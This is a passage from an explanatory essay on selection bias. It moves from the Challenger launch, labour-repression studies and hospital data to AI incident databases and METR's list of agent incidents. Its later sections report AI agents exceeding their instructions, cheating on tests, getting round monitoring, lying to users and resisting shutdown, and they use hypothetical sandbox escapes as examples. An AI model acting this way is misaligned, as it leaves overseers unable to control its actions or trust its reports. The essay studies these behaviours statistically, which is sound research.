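From the 23 flights whose boosters NASA could inspect afterwards, Dalal and colleagues estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. The coldest earlier flight was at 53°F, so the first estimate extends the trend 22 degrees below any data. The full record is therefore stronger evidence that cold mattered than it is for the size of the effect at 31°F.

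The launch had other causes besides the faulty plot. The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision didn't know about the recent O-ring problems, or that the contractor had at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. Some people on the call had argued for a delay on physical grounds that didn't depend on the plot. *Representation and Misrepresentation* also objects to the popular account by Edward Tufte, a writer on data display, who faulted the engineers for having the information they needed but not presenting it clearly.

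### Countries chosen for their growth

The Challenger group saw no pattern among the damaged flights and inferred that temperature had no effect. Political scientists who studied fast-growing economies made the opposite error when they inferred that a trait shared by all the successful countries had caused their success.

Many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. They usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast while their governments kept tight control of trade unions. They offered several plausible mechanisms, such as cheap labour for export industries and reassurance for foreign investors. In 1990 the political scientist Barbara Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, pointed out that these scholars were assuming, without checking, that slow-growing countries repressed labour less.

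She checked by scoring developing countries from 1 (free unions and regular legal strikes) to 4 (unions banned or wholly controlled, or severe violence against workers), and comparing the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among the usual five countries, repression and growth were both fairly high but unrelated to each other. Among East Asian countries, growth tended to be higher where repression was higher, and repression accounted for 56% of the variance in growth (a correlation of about +0.75). In the wider sample of developing countries, growth tended to be slightly lower where repression was higher, and repression accounted for 7% of the variance (a correlation of about −0.26).

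East Asian economies grew by 5.2% a year on average, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. Choosing countries from East Asia therefore came close to choosing fast-growing ones, even though nobody chose them for their growth rates.

Geddes doesn't claim to have refuted the theory. Her test has only two variables, and other influences on growth could be hiding a real effect. Some versions of the theory apply only to countries that have already industrialised to some degree, so she also tested only those at least as advanced as South Korea. She again found no straight-line relationship, although moderate repression seemed to go with faster growth than either extreme. That pattern depended heavily on Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea, and it faded when she added a few less advanced countries. Her scores are also rough, which tends to pull a correlation towards zero but would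 not normally turn a strong positive correlation into a negative one. The simple claim that more repression brings more growth therefore fits her results poorly.

Her second example is Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), a study of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Skocpol argued that military pressure from abroad sets off a chain of events that ends in revolution if a country's landowners are strong enough to block reform and its peasant villages are independent enough to rebel. Her design was more careful than that of the growth studies, because she tested the parts of the argument about landowners and villages against Prussia, Japan, Britain and Germany, which had no such revolution. She had no similar contrast for the first step, from foreign threat to revolutionary crisis.

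Geddes tested that step on nine Latin American countries that seemed to have the required social structure. She counted a country as threatened if it had lost a war and had also been invaded or lost territory, and she allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow.

| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat in the previous 20 years | 1 (Bolivia, 1952) | 7 |
| No such defeat | 2 (Mexico, 1910; Nicaragua, 1979) | All other periods |

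Seven of the eight defeats led to no revolution. A study of three famous revolutions could not have shown this, because it would have left out any country that was badly threatened but had no revolution. Specialists could dispute the result, because it assumes that peasants in these countries were as independent as the theory requires.

Even a complete list of existing cases can leave out the ones that matter. Geddes imagines a military innovation in the sixteenth century that states had to adopt or be conquered. A historian who studied every eighteenth-century state would find the innovation in all of them and could not tell that it had made any difference. Agents on the market may pose a similar problem if developers withdraw the worst-behaved ones before release.

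### Hospital patients and COVID-19 tests

In medicine, the missing cases are often people who never went to hospital. *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) showed that hospital admission can make unrelated diseases appear linked. More than 30 years passed before anyone demonstrated the effect with real patients. *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias* (Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues) did so with household surveys that recorded both illnesses and hospital stays. The surveys also covered people who had stayed at home, so the researchers could calculate the same odds ratio with and without those people.

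*Bias in Analytic Research* (1979), by the epidemiologist David Sackett, gives two of the comparisons.

| Pair of conditions | Odds ratio in all 2,784 people | Odds ratio in the 257 recently in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory disease; disease of the bones and organs of movement | 1.06 | 4.06 |
| Allergic or metabolic disease; fatigue | 1.89 | 0.37 |

Respiratory and bone disease, the first pair, are almost unrelated in the population but strongly linked among hospital patients because of differences in admission rates. Of the people with both diseases, 29% had been in hospital, compared with 7% of those with only respiratory disease, 10% of those with only bone disease and 9% of those with neither. The selection factor from the previous section, calculated from the unrounded rates, is about 3.8. Multiplying the population odds ratio of 1.06 by the unrounded factor gives about 4.06,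 the odds ratio among hospital patients.

For the second pair, the link was positive in the population but negative among hospital patients. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the first, because only one hospital patient had both conditions. A second such patient would have doubled the odds ratio, and the 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 2.8 includes the population figure. The first comparison relies on five patients with both diseases, and its interval of about 1.3 to 12 only just excludes the population figure of 1.06.

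Researchers faced the same problem, with much larger numbers, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Tests were scarce, and researchers mostly knew who was infected only among people who had taken one. In *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) examined UK Biobank, a long-running health study in which 1,410 of 486,967 participants had test data. They compared these people with the rest on 2,556 characteristics and found that 811, nearly a third, were associated with having had a test, including frailty, medication, air pollution, income and ancestry. Any of these could appear linked to infection among the tested people simply because it affected who got a test.

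Results for ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, were unstable. Griffith and colleagues describe an analysis of a symptom-tracking app in which people taking these drugs were twice as likely to report symptoms that suggested COVID-19. In an earlier, smaller version of the same data, the odds ratio was above four. Among users who had taken a test, the drugs seemed slightly protective, but there was no clear evidence of a link in either direction. The drugs' effect on the body presumably did not change between these samples, so the simplest explanation is differences in who was included.

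Neither of these examples had infection data for everyone, so they show that selection could mislead but not what the right answer was. Denmark came closer, because it offered free tests to all residents and linked the results to national registers. Zhang, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of potential collider bias in estimating the association between long-term exposure*, followed 3.7 million people there to see whether those who breathed dirtier air were more likely to die of COVID-19. In the whole population, each step up in fine-particle pollution was associated with a 23% higher death rate from the disease (95% confidence interval 4% to 44%). The increase was 8% among people with a positive test and 4% among hospital patients. The confidence intervals for these two smaller estimates both included zero, so a researcher who had only patient records would have reported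 no clear link.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to collider bias, but part of it may have another cause. If pollution makes people more likely to catch the virus, the 23% includes that extra risk, whereas a study of people already infected leaves it out. The smaller figure could then be a fair estimate of how much more deadly pollution makes an existing infection.

### The rule against selecting on the outcome

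Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba made the lesson a rule for political science in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994). Researchers who want to estimate causal effects should avoid studies in which every case has the same outcome, because such studies cannot show what effect any cause had on that outcome. They may instead select cases by the supposed cause, which does not bias the regression slope under the conditions given in the previous section. By this rule, a list of boundary breaches can't show what makes agents more likely to breach, though it can still help explain differences among the breaches.

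In *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), Collier and Mahoney argue that selection bias should worry people who write case studies even if they don't care whether their findings hold elsewhere. One danger they identify is "complexification based on extreme cases". The figures in the previous section suggest how this can happen. When the true correlation between overreach and deception is 0.6, the most deceptive 5% of runs score 2.06 standard deviations above average on deception. Overreach accounts for 0.74 of that and everything else for 1.32. An investigator who reads only these transcripts will find many unusual circumstances, all of them real, and may build an elaborate theory that fits few other runs.

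But Collier and Mahoney also think that critics of case studies have misunderstood the dependent variable, the outcome that a study sets out to explain. A set of revolutions has no variance in whether a revolution happened, but plenty in how long it lasted or how many people died. A critic who assumes that a study set out to explain whether revolutions happen may be attacking one that set out to explain their length or death toll.

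Studying only positive examples also has practical advantages. Researchers have to understand an outcome before they can measure its causes across hundreds of cases, and studying a few examples closely is often the quickest way to learn what to measure. Geddes calls such studies ideal for working out how an outcome comes about and for suggesting causes, although she denies that they can test the resulting theories. She also admits that a rigorous test of Skocpol's argument would be nearly impossible, because judging the position of landowners and villages takes too much research to repeat for many randomly chosen countries. A defender of such studies could add that a wide sample may mislead as much as a narrow, well-measured one if its cases are badly measured.

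Case studies may also contain more comparison than their lists of cases suggest. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, observe that authors often bring background cases into the analysis informally. A historian of three revolutions also knows about countries that had none, and a security engineer who reads about an agent's breach knows what an ordinary run looks like. This is a fair point, but the comparison is reliable only if the background knowledge is correct. The scholars of labour repression also had beliefs about the countries they had not studied, but Geddes found repression just as common in the slow-growing ones.

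### Testing a necessary condition

The rule has a clear exception for claims that a condition is necessary, meaning that the outcome doesn't happen without it. Douglas Dion argued in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study* (1998) that researchers can test such a claim using only cases where the outcome occurred, because only a case with the outcome but without the condition can refute it. Cases with the condition but not the outcome are compatible with the claim, because a necessary condition doesn't have to be sufficient.

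Suppose someone claims that agents escape from sandboxes only if an administrator's password is within reach. An analyst collects 20 escapes and finds such a password in all 20. A single escape without one would have refuted the claim, so the claim has passed a real test. But there could still be exceptions. If 14% of all escapes happened without a password, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

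A condition present in nearly every run will pass this test even if it is unrelated to escaping. If a condition is unrelated, the chance that all the escapes have it is the share of all runs that have it, raised to the power of the number of escapes.

| Share of all runs with a password within reach | Chance that 5 out of 5 escapes have one | Chance that 20 out of 20 escapes have one |
|---|---|---|
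| 50% | 3% | 1 in a million |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

If half of all runs have a password within reach, then even five escapes that all had one are good evidence of a link. If 99% of runs do, then 20 such escapes are almost no evidence. A switched-on computer is also necessary for an escape, but every run has one, so it doesn't help explain why only some runs end in an escape.

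The analyst therefore needs some comparison cases after all, but does not have to score ordinary runs in full. Checking a random sample of a few hundred runs for passwords alone would show which row of the table applies.

Selection can also remove the cases that would refute the claim. Suppose a fifth of escapes happen without a password, but these do less damage and are a tenth as likely as the others to be collected. About 98% of the recorded escapes would then involve a password, and a list of 20 would include no escape without one about six times in ten.

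Skocpol's argument shows how the definition of a condition affects the test. She wrote that foreign threats had contributed to "virtually all outbreaks of revolutionary crises", which is close to saying that revolutions require them. The seven defeats without a revolution do not count against that claim. The revolutions in Mexico and Nicaragua might, because neither country met Geddes's threshold for a foreign threat. Geddes doesn't insist on this, because her threshold was so high that both countries could have been under serious foreign pressure without meeting it. She adds that any measure loose enough to count them as threatened would also add dozens of country-years in which a threat led to no revolution.

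Those extra years would not refute a necessary condition either, but they would make the test for one easier to pass. Nine countries over 150 years make about 1,350 country-years, of which a few dozen are a small share. But if each threat counts for 20 years, as in Geddes's test, three or four dozen scattered threats could cover half the record. By chance, all three revolutions would then fall within 20 years of a threat one time in eight.

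### Evidence from inside one case

Process tracing examines a single case instead of comparing outcomes across cases. The investigator works out what traces each possible cause would have left, then looks for them in the expected order. One case can contain many traces, and a missing trace can rule out a possible cause.

The Challenger investigation worked partly in this way. The Presidential Commission considered whether heat from the air rushing past had damaged the external fuel tank. It noted that this heating would not have peaked until about 90 seconds into the flight, and that when the shuttle broke up at 73 seconds, the heating was well within what the tank could bear. Films showed no sign that the tank had lost its protective foam. Another possible cause was a hydrogen leak. Tests indicated that even a small leak would have been visible, and that a leak at lift-off would have ignited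 almost at once, with open flames and thick black smoke.

None of this reasoning required a sample of successful launches, so studying only failed flights does not undermine it. It relied on general knowledge from tests and physics, such as how hydrogen burns and how much heat a tank can withstand. Investigators of AI agents have less such knowledge, because nobody can yet say with the same confidence what evidence a given motive would leave in a transcript.

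The sequence of events in the last flight could show that a joint had leaked, but not how often joints were damaged at 50°F or 70°F. For that, the Commission needed data from all 24 flights, including those on which nothing had gone wrong.

The same holds for the payroll agent described earlier. Its logs would show that it left its test folder and then denied it, and the denial would have been true if it had stayed in the folder. That is good evidence that the breach led to the lie in this case. An agent that had stayed in the folder might still have lied about something else, such as whether its repair worked, and one agent's logs can't show how often that happens.

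## Databases built from news, submissions and legal reports

Researchers use databases of many incidents to learn how often a kind of incident happens, or what tends to happen alongside it. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, where people choose the entries, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to choose them.

### How events get in

The AI Incident Database counts an event as an incident if an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The editors don't define harm strictly. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains that contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred.

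Anyone can submit an event, but a few people supply much of the material. Mengesha and colleagues report 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, though some actively search for them. Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent one report while a handful had sent hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors.

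One editor's searches can change what the database contains. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added to the database between May and July 2026. Reports of faked election videos had prompted Atherton to search Kosovo's press and work backwards to earlier cases. Of the 25 entries he files under political influence, 14 concern Kosovo. An analyst comparing countries would find a strong link between Kosovo and political deepfakes, partly because Atherton searched there. He warns readers about this, and his search found local cases that the international press had missed. He described similar searches of Balkan news and fact-checking services in an earlier roundup.

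The OECD's monitor starts from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, discards those that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models also classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a possible harm. The OECD gives two figures for how many events pass this screening, around 10 a day in one place and an average of 30 in another. It adopted the method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries to match, so a trend that spans that date may partly reflect the change.

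The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. Lawsuits and follow-up stories often appear months later, so one much-discussed incident can fill several entries. Mengesha and colleagues also found entries that described a general pattern instead of a single event.

At the time of the paper, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By mid-November 2026, the newest incidents on the AI Incident Database home page were numbered up to 1828. These are serial numbers, not a count, but the two were close in the spring, when the numbers had reached 1470. By early December, the OECD monitor held about 19,565 incidents and hazards. That total includes speeches and other remarks, because many hazards are only warnings. Seven of the 18 newest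 entries recorded a warning, including Elon Musk's remarks about human extinction and a talk on deepfakes that the Greek prime minister gave to students.

### What the harm criterion fixes and what the news distorts

Every incident in the OECD's monitor involves an AI system and a harm that the models classified as having happened. The incidents include no cases without AI or without harm for comparison, so they can't show whether using AI makes harm more likely. Adding the hazards provides cases without harm, but they were included because harm seemed plausible, so they don't represent ordinary, harmless use.

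The harm criterion also reduces variation in other traits, such as whether an incident happened before or after deployment, because a system usually has to be in use before it can harm anyone. *How is AI harming us?*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes a tracker run by MIT researchers that classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity. MIT reports that only 2% of incidents happened before deployment and that about half were intentional. Even if every pre-deployment incident were intentional, the strongest positive link these proportions allow, the correlation (phi) between pre-deployment timing and intent would be only +0.14, so an analyst might dismiss a link that was as strong as it could be.

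Scores for environmental damage vary even less. An older page of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* notes that only one incident scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage, so any correlation with that score would depend on a single case. Gradual damage from many sources rarely produces an event that a newspaper can report, so the low scores don't show that AI does little environmental damage.

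News coverage skews other traits without making them the same in every incident. It favours dramatic events and victims who can attract attention, and under-represents AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals. A correlation between two such traits may reflect journalists' choices as much as the behaviour of AI systems.

### Comparing incidents with each other

Researchers can still compare incidents within a database if the trait they are studying varies there. Richards and colleagues examined which kinds of incident drew a response, using 962 incidents and 4,743 reports downloaded from the AI Incident Database in March 2025. Editors had tagged 48 of the incidents as having a "response", which originally meant an official statement from the developer or the organisation using the system.

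In 9.4% of incidents, nobody had identified either the developer or the user of the system, and four-fifths of these involved deepfakes. These anonymous incidents made up 29% of those that drew a response. By these percentages, about 14 of the 90 anonymous incidents drew a response (16%), compared with 34 of the other 872 (4%), an odds ratio of about 4.5. Richards and colleagues conclude that incidents without an identifiable culprit provoke the greatest demand for action.

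Selection could produce the same pattern. When pupils pass around fake nude images of classmates, a newspaper may hear of it only because parents or the police reacted, but a fatal Tesla crash is news whether or not Tesla comments. If a response made an anonymous incident 4.5 times as likely to enter the database and had no effect on other incidents, the whole odds ratio could appear even if people responded equally often to both kinds.

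The tags are also unreliable. The researchers found that 97% of the tagged reports weren't official responses. Most recorded the reactions of victims, legislators and other outsiders, or comments that companies gave only when journalists or regulators asked. Richards and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and limit their claims to the documented incidents. Selection affects their close reading of individual cases less. Microsoft responded to its chatbot Tay's racist tweets with a blog post, but when the company had harmed an organisation, it opened an official probe within a month. They treat this as tentative evidence that organisations get better responses than individual users do, and a few cases can't support a stronger conclusion.

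In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers and 197 developers which traits an AI system should have for each of 171 tasks, using 12 pairs of opposites such as "imaginative" and "practical". Their abstract refers to 1,524 incident reports. In the body of the paper, they start from 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database, identify 286 that happened at work, and analyse the 214 that match a surveyed task.

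GPT-5 used news coverage of each incident to judge whether the AI system had shown the opposite of a trait that workers wanted, and whether the incident would have happened without that mismatch. By this test, mismatches caused 179 of the 214 incidents (84%).

That figure has no comparison group. The researchers dropped the 78 tasks that appeared in no incident and didn't examine uneventful uses of AI for the other 93. Testing whether mismatched traits are linked to incidents would require data on those uneventful uses.

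| Share of uneventful uses with mismatched traits | Odds ratio between mismatch and incident |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1 |
| 84% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 0.3 |

In the last row, incidents would be less common when the traits were mismatched.

Press articles seldom contain the evidence needed to say what would have happened with a different system. This weakens a possible defence of the causal claim by De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues, that it rests on examining each case, much like process tracing, and so needs no comparison group. Human reviewers largely agreed with the model's ratings, but they were judging the same coverage. Some of the traits are also close to being descriptions of the failure itself. The most common mismatch, in 59% of the mismatched tasks, was a system that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". A chatbot that invents court cases is imprecise by definition, so finding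 imprecision in such incidents is little help in identifying their cause.

No incident involved a system that was too warm or too empathetic, and almost none involved one that was too polite. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues warn against concluding from this that politeness is safe. They note that overly agreeable chatbots have done severe harm in mental health settings, and that such failures in the workplace may surface slowly or not be newsworthy.

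They also attribute 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers, because the developers they surveyed preferred a trait that workers didn't want. Those developers had not necessarily built the systems in the incidents, so their preferences are weak evidence of what the actual designers intended.

Users of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* make their own comparisons between incidents. Simon Mylius, one of the tracker's creators, told TIME that the AI Incident Database mixes so many technologies that patterns are very difficult to see. On an older page of the tracker, MIT invited users to explore "patterns and correlations between risk types and harm severities". Users can calculate these correlations because both variables differ from incident to incident, but both also affect which incidents get into the news.

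Suppose there are 1,000 robotaxi crashes and 1,000 cases of biased credit scoring, and 10% of each are severe. If the press reports 80% of the severe crashes and 40% of the minor ones, the database receives 80 severe crashes and 360 minor ones. If the press is less interested in credit scoring and reports 20% of the severe cases and 1% of the minor ones, the database receives 20 severe cases and 9 minor ones. In the database, 18% of crashes but 69% of credit-scoring cases are severe. The type with less coverage looks far more dangerous because the press leaves out almost all of its minor cases.

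Users can add a further selection effect, because the current site lets them keep only incidents in which at least one category of harm passed a chosen threshold. An incident with little physical harm then stays only if it scored high in another category, such as financial loss. This is an either-or rule like the one for overreach and deception, and it lowers the correlations between types of harm.

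The page no longer mentions correlations. Instead, MIT tells users to treat patterns as indicative and check them through further analysis. MIT says the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study comparing eight language models with two expert reviewers. More accurate labels would make the comparisons more precise but would not add the minor credit-scoring cases that nobody reported.

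A type of incident can also become more common while its share falls, if other types grow faster. MIT reports that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud and scams rose. For example, if capability failures rose from 50 out of 100 incidents to 80 out of 400, their share would fall from 50% to 20%. The same caution applies to OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts 14 themes by whether their share of media coverage is growing, intermittent or declining.

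A catalogue that picked one incident per failure mode per year would list common and rare failures equally often. Readers could learn what kinds of failure exist but not which were becoming more frequent.

### A rising count and a falling rate

Mengesha and colleagues try to get around the problem by estimating the denominator from other sources. Their main example is conversations in which people in the United States turn to chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, and whether that number changed between 2024 and 2025.

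The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. Some of the later entries summarised many cases at once, including an OpenAI statement about users who showed signs of suicidal thinking, so the estimated number of harmful conversations behind the 12 entries ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

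They then made an estimate from usage data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers used ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the proportion of its users in the United States to estimate that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Applying the 0.15% rate to these users gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

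To estimate how many went badly, they used OpenAI's published comparisons of how its models handled difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They assumed that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
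| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

These estimates imply that the number of harmful conversations rose while the share of conversations that were harmful fell. Database entries rose much faster than the estimated harm, and on their own would have suggested that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

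The fall in the rate comes entirely from the assumed response percentages, not from the incident databases. The 60% for 2024 is an assumption, and the 33% for 2025 is an average of the three assumed figures, weighted by the number of conversations in each period. The estimate also applies OpenAI's comparisons to every other chatbot. If ChatGPT had 65% of the conversations in 2025 and the other chatbots hadn't improved at all, the harmful share would have fallen only to about 43%.

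Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. They assume each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then draw many random values within these limits. Exposure rises and the harm rate falls in 58.6% of the draws, both rise in 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% are unclassifiable. The draws treat the four estimates as independent, but they calculated harm from exposure. An error in the number of users would therefore affect both and largely cancel out in the rate, while an error in the response percentages would not cancel out.

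They also point out that the averages may hide differences between groups. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, who are heavy users of companion chatbots designed to agree with them. The rate could have fallen overall while rising for these users.

Deliberate misuse is harder to include in such a calculation because attackers don't announce how often they try, and failed attempts go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they couldn't classify either trend.

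### Reporting duties as inclusion criteria

Legal reporting could make an incident's inclusion depend on a duty that applies to famous and obscure companies alike, rather than on journalists' interest. But the legal threshold for reporting also limits which incidents are included. Mengesha and colleagues describe the duties as narrow. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models, and cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. None of the three laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, so outside researchers may never see them.

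Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that rules of this kind miss events because most require confirmed harm. As they read the EU Act, all four categories of serious incident require actual harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may detect a theft, or see its model helping someone with a biological weapon, and have no way of learning whether harm followed.

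High thresholds also exclude moderate harms. Gomez and colleagues cite SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. Assessing each event separately can also miss harm that builds up across events. At the peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Gomez and colleagues judge that a single image might score 2 or 3 on their five-point severity scale, while the millions of images together reach 4 or 5.

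The researchers developed these criticisms by designing eight reporting criteria of their own and applying them to ten incidents. Five incidents qualified for international escalation, two for an alert and three for neither. Even these criteria excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, although the researchers had designed them to catch some dangers before any harm occurred. They chose the ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk, so the exercise shows ways rules can fail but not how often they do.

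One of SB 53's reporting triggers would distort the relationship between harm and deception in the reports the state receives. Gomez and colleagues say that a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls is the only trigger that doesn't need confirmed harm. If so, every report must involve harm, deception or both. Suppose the state receives 40 reports, of which 25 involve only harm, 10 only deception and 5 both. The correlation (phi) between harm and deception in these reports is −0.75, and a researcher who didn't know the reporting rule might conclude that deceptive models rarely do harm.

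An alternative is to require reports of certain events, as public health rules do. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar automatic reporting requirement for a short list of AI events, including theft of model weights and loss of control. The reports would cover these events whether or not they led to harm, so researchers could compare the two groups.

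## Collections scored for how the agent behaved

The databases in the previous section mostly classify incidents by the resulting harm. Other collections grade the agent's conduct, such as how far it exceeded its instructions or how hard it tried to hide this. These grades vary between entries, so anyone can correlate them. But the collectors also chose the entries by the agent's conduct, which affects any such correlation.

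### METR's 44 incidents

METR gathered its incidents for a report on the risks from the most advanced AI systems in February and March 2026, and it adds new ones as it finds them. The list held 44 incidents in June 2026. METR includes only actions that were clearly against the user's intention, and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It used three sources and selected incidents differently from each.

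| Source | Entries | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests of what models can do | 18 | The most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions, after a quick review |
| Public documents | 24 | Every incident with enough detail that an AI agent found in a search |
| Companies taking part in the assessment | 2 | Incidents that the companies shared anonymously |

Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Nearly half the list therefore depends on what one company chose to publish. Anthropic's agents may not misbehave more than other companies' agents, since a company that published nothing would have no entries from this source.

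METR grades overreach and deception separately, each in four tiers of required oversight. The scale runs from agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, through those that got round routine security or monitoring, to those that resisted a human investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, then places each incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

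The two scales overlap a little. METR's examples of overreach include circumventing safeguards, and its examples of deception include erasing evidence. An agent that deleted a security log would have done both, so some incidents could score on both scales because of a single action.

METR reports that 25 of the 44 incidents involve elements of both traits. The individual scores are in an appendix to its full report, but the effect of the selection rule doesn't depend on them. Let b be the number of incidents with overreach only.

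| | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach | 25 | b |
| No overreach | 19 − b | 0 |

METR's rule excludes every run in which the agent did its job and reported it honestly, and those runs would go in the bottom-right cell. If every listed incident has at least one of the two traits, that cell is empty and phi can't be positive, as with any either-or rule.

| Overreach only | Deception only | phi |
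|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | undefined |
| 18 | 1 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 5 | −0.24 |
| 10 | 9 | −0.28 |

A few entries might have neither trait. An agent that exploits a flaw in a test and openly reports it has acted against the user's intention, but a grader could decide that it stayed within bounds and hid nothing. If three of the 44 incidents were like this and the other 16 divided evenly, phi would be +0.03, and with five such incidents it would be +0.20. The sign of phi would then depend on how the grader treated a few borderline cases.

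Including ordinary runs would change the result far more. Adding 10,000 runs with neither trait to the last row of the table would give a phi of +0.72. That is probably too high, because a real sample of 10,000 ordinary runs would also include small lies and minor oversteps. Most of these would involve only one of the traits and would never have reached METR's list.

Still, agents both overreached and deceived in 25 of the 44 listed incidents. Among the listed incidents with overreach, between 57% and 100% also involved deception, depending on how many of the other 19 involved overreach. In five of the 44, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. A company that relies on agents to report their own oversteps has good reason to stop, whatever the correlation between overreach and deception in ordinary use.

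The 57% is less useful as an estimate for all misbehaving agents, partly because METR kept the cheating solutions it found most interesting. An agent that cheats and then lies about it is arguably more interesting than one that only cheats. Suppose 30% of the cheating solutions also involved lying, and reviewers were four times as likely to pick one of these as one of the others. About 11 of the 18 chosen incidents would then involve lying, compared with about five in a random draw.

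The scoring could raise or lower the correlation. METR warns that public accounts often contain very little information, which makes them harder to grade. If a short account describes a break-in but not what the agent told its user afterwards, a grader may miss a lie and record only overreach. But one model scores both traits from the same account, so a dramatic description could raise both scores. More capable agents may also score higher on both scales, because they can do things that are harder to copy and harder to discover. The scores would then rise together even if overreaching didn't make agents lie.

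METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete the task or appear to have done so. METR is claiming that at least one of these behaviours is common. It doesn't claim that its chart shows whether they go together in agents generally.

Even so, a claim that agents routinely do something needs a denominator, which the list of 44 doesn't have. METR's tests help because METR also counted how many apparently successful runs on long tasks involved cheating. But counting only apparent successes also introduces some selection. For example, an agent might cheat in 10 of 100 attempts at a hard task and appear to succeed in all 10, while succeeding in 20 of the 90 honest attempts. Cheating would then account for 10% of attempts but 33% of apparent successes.

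METR also uses the incidents to judge how severe agents' misbehaviour has been. One version of its chart marks the incidents that were almost as severe as what an agent would have to do to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Choosing the most striking incidents suits this purpose, because adding hundreds of mild ones would not change the worst case on record.

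### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

METR used readers and software to pick a few dozen incidents from detailed documents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues started with millions of posts on X and used language models to discard almost all of them. Each post had to include an image or a shared chat, mention AI, and contain either a word related to scheming or an expression of alarm. The search terms included "without permission", "gaslight" and "holy crap".

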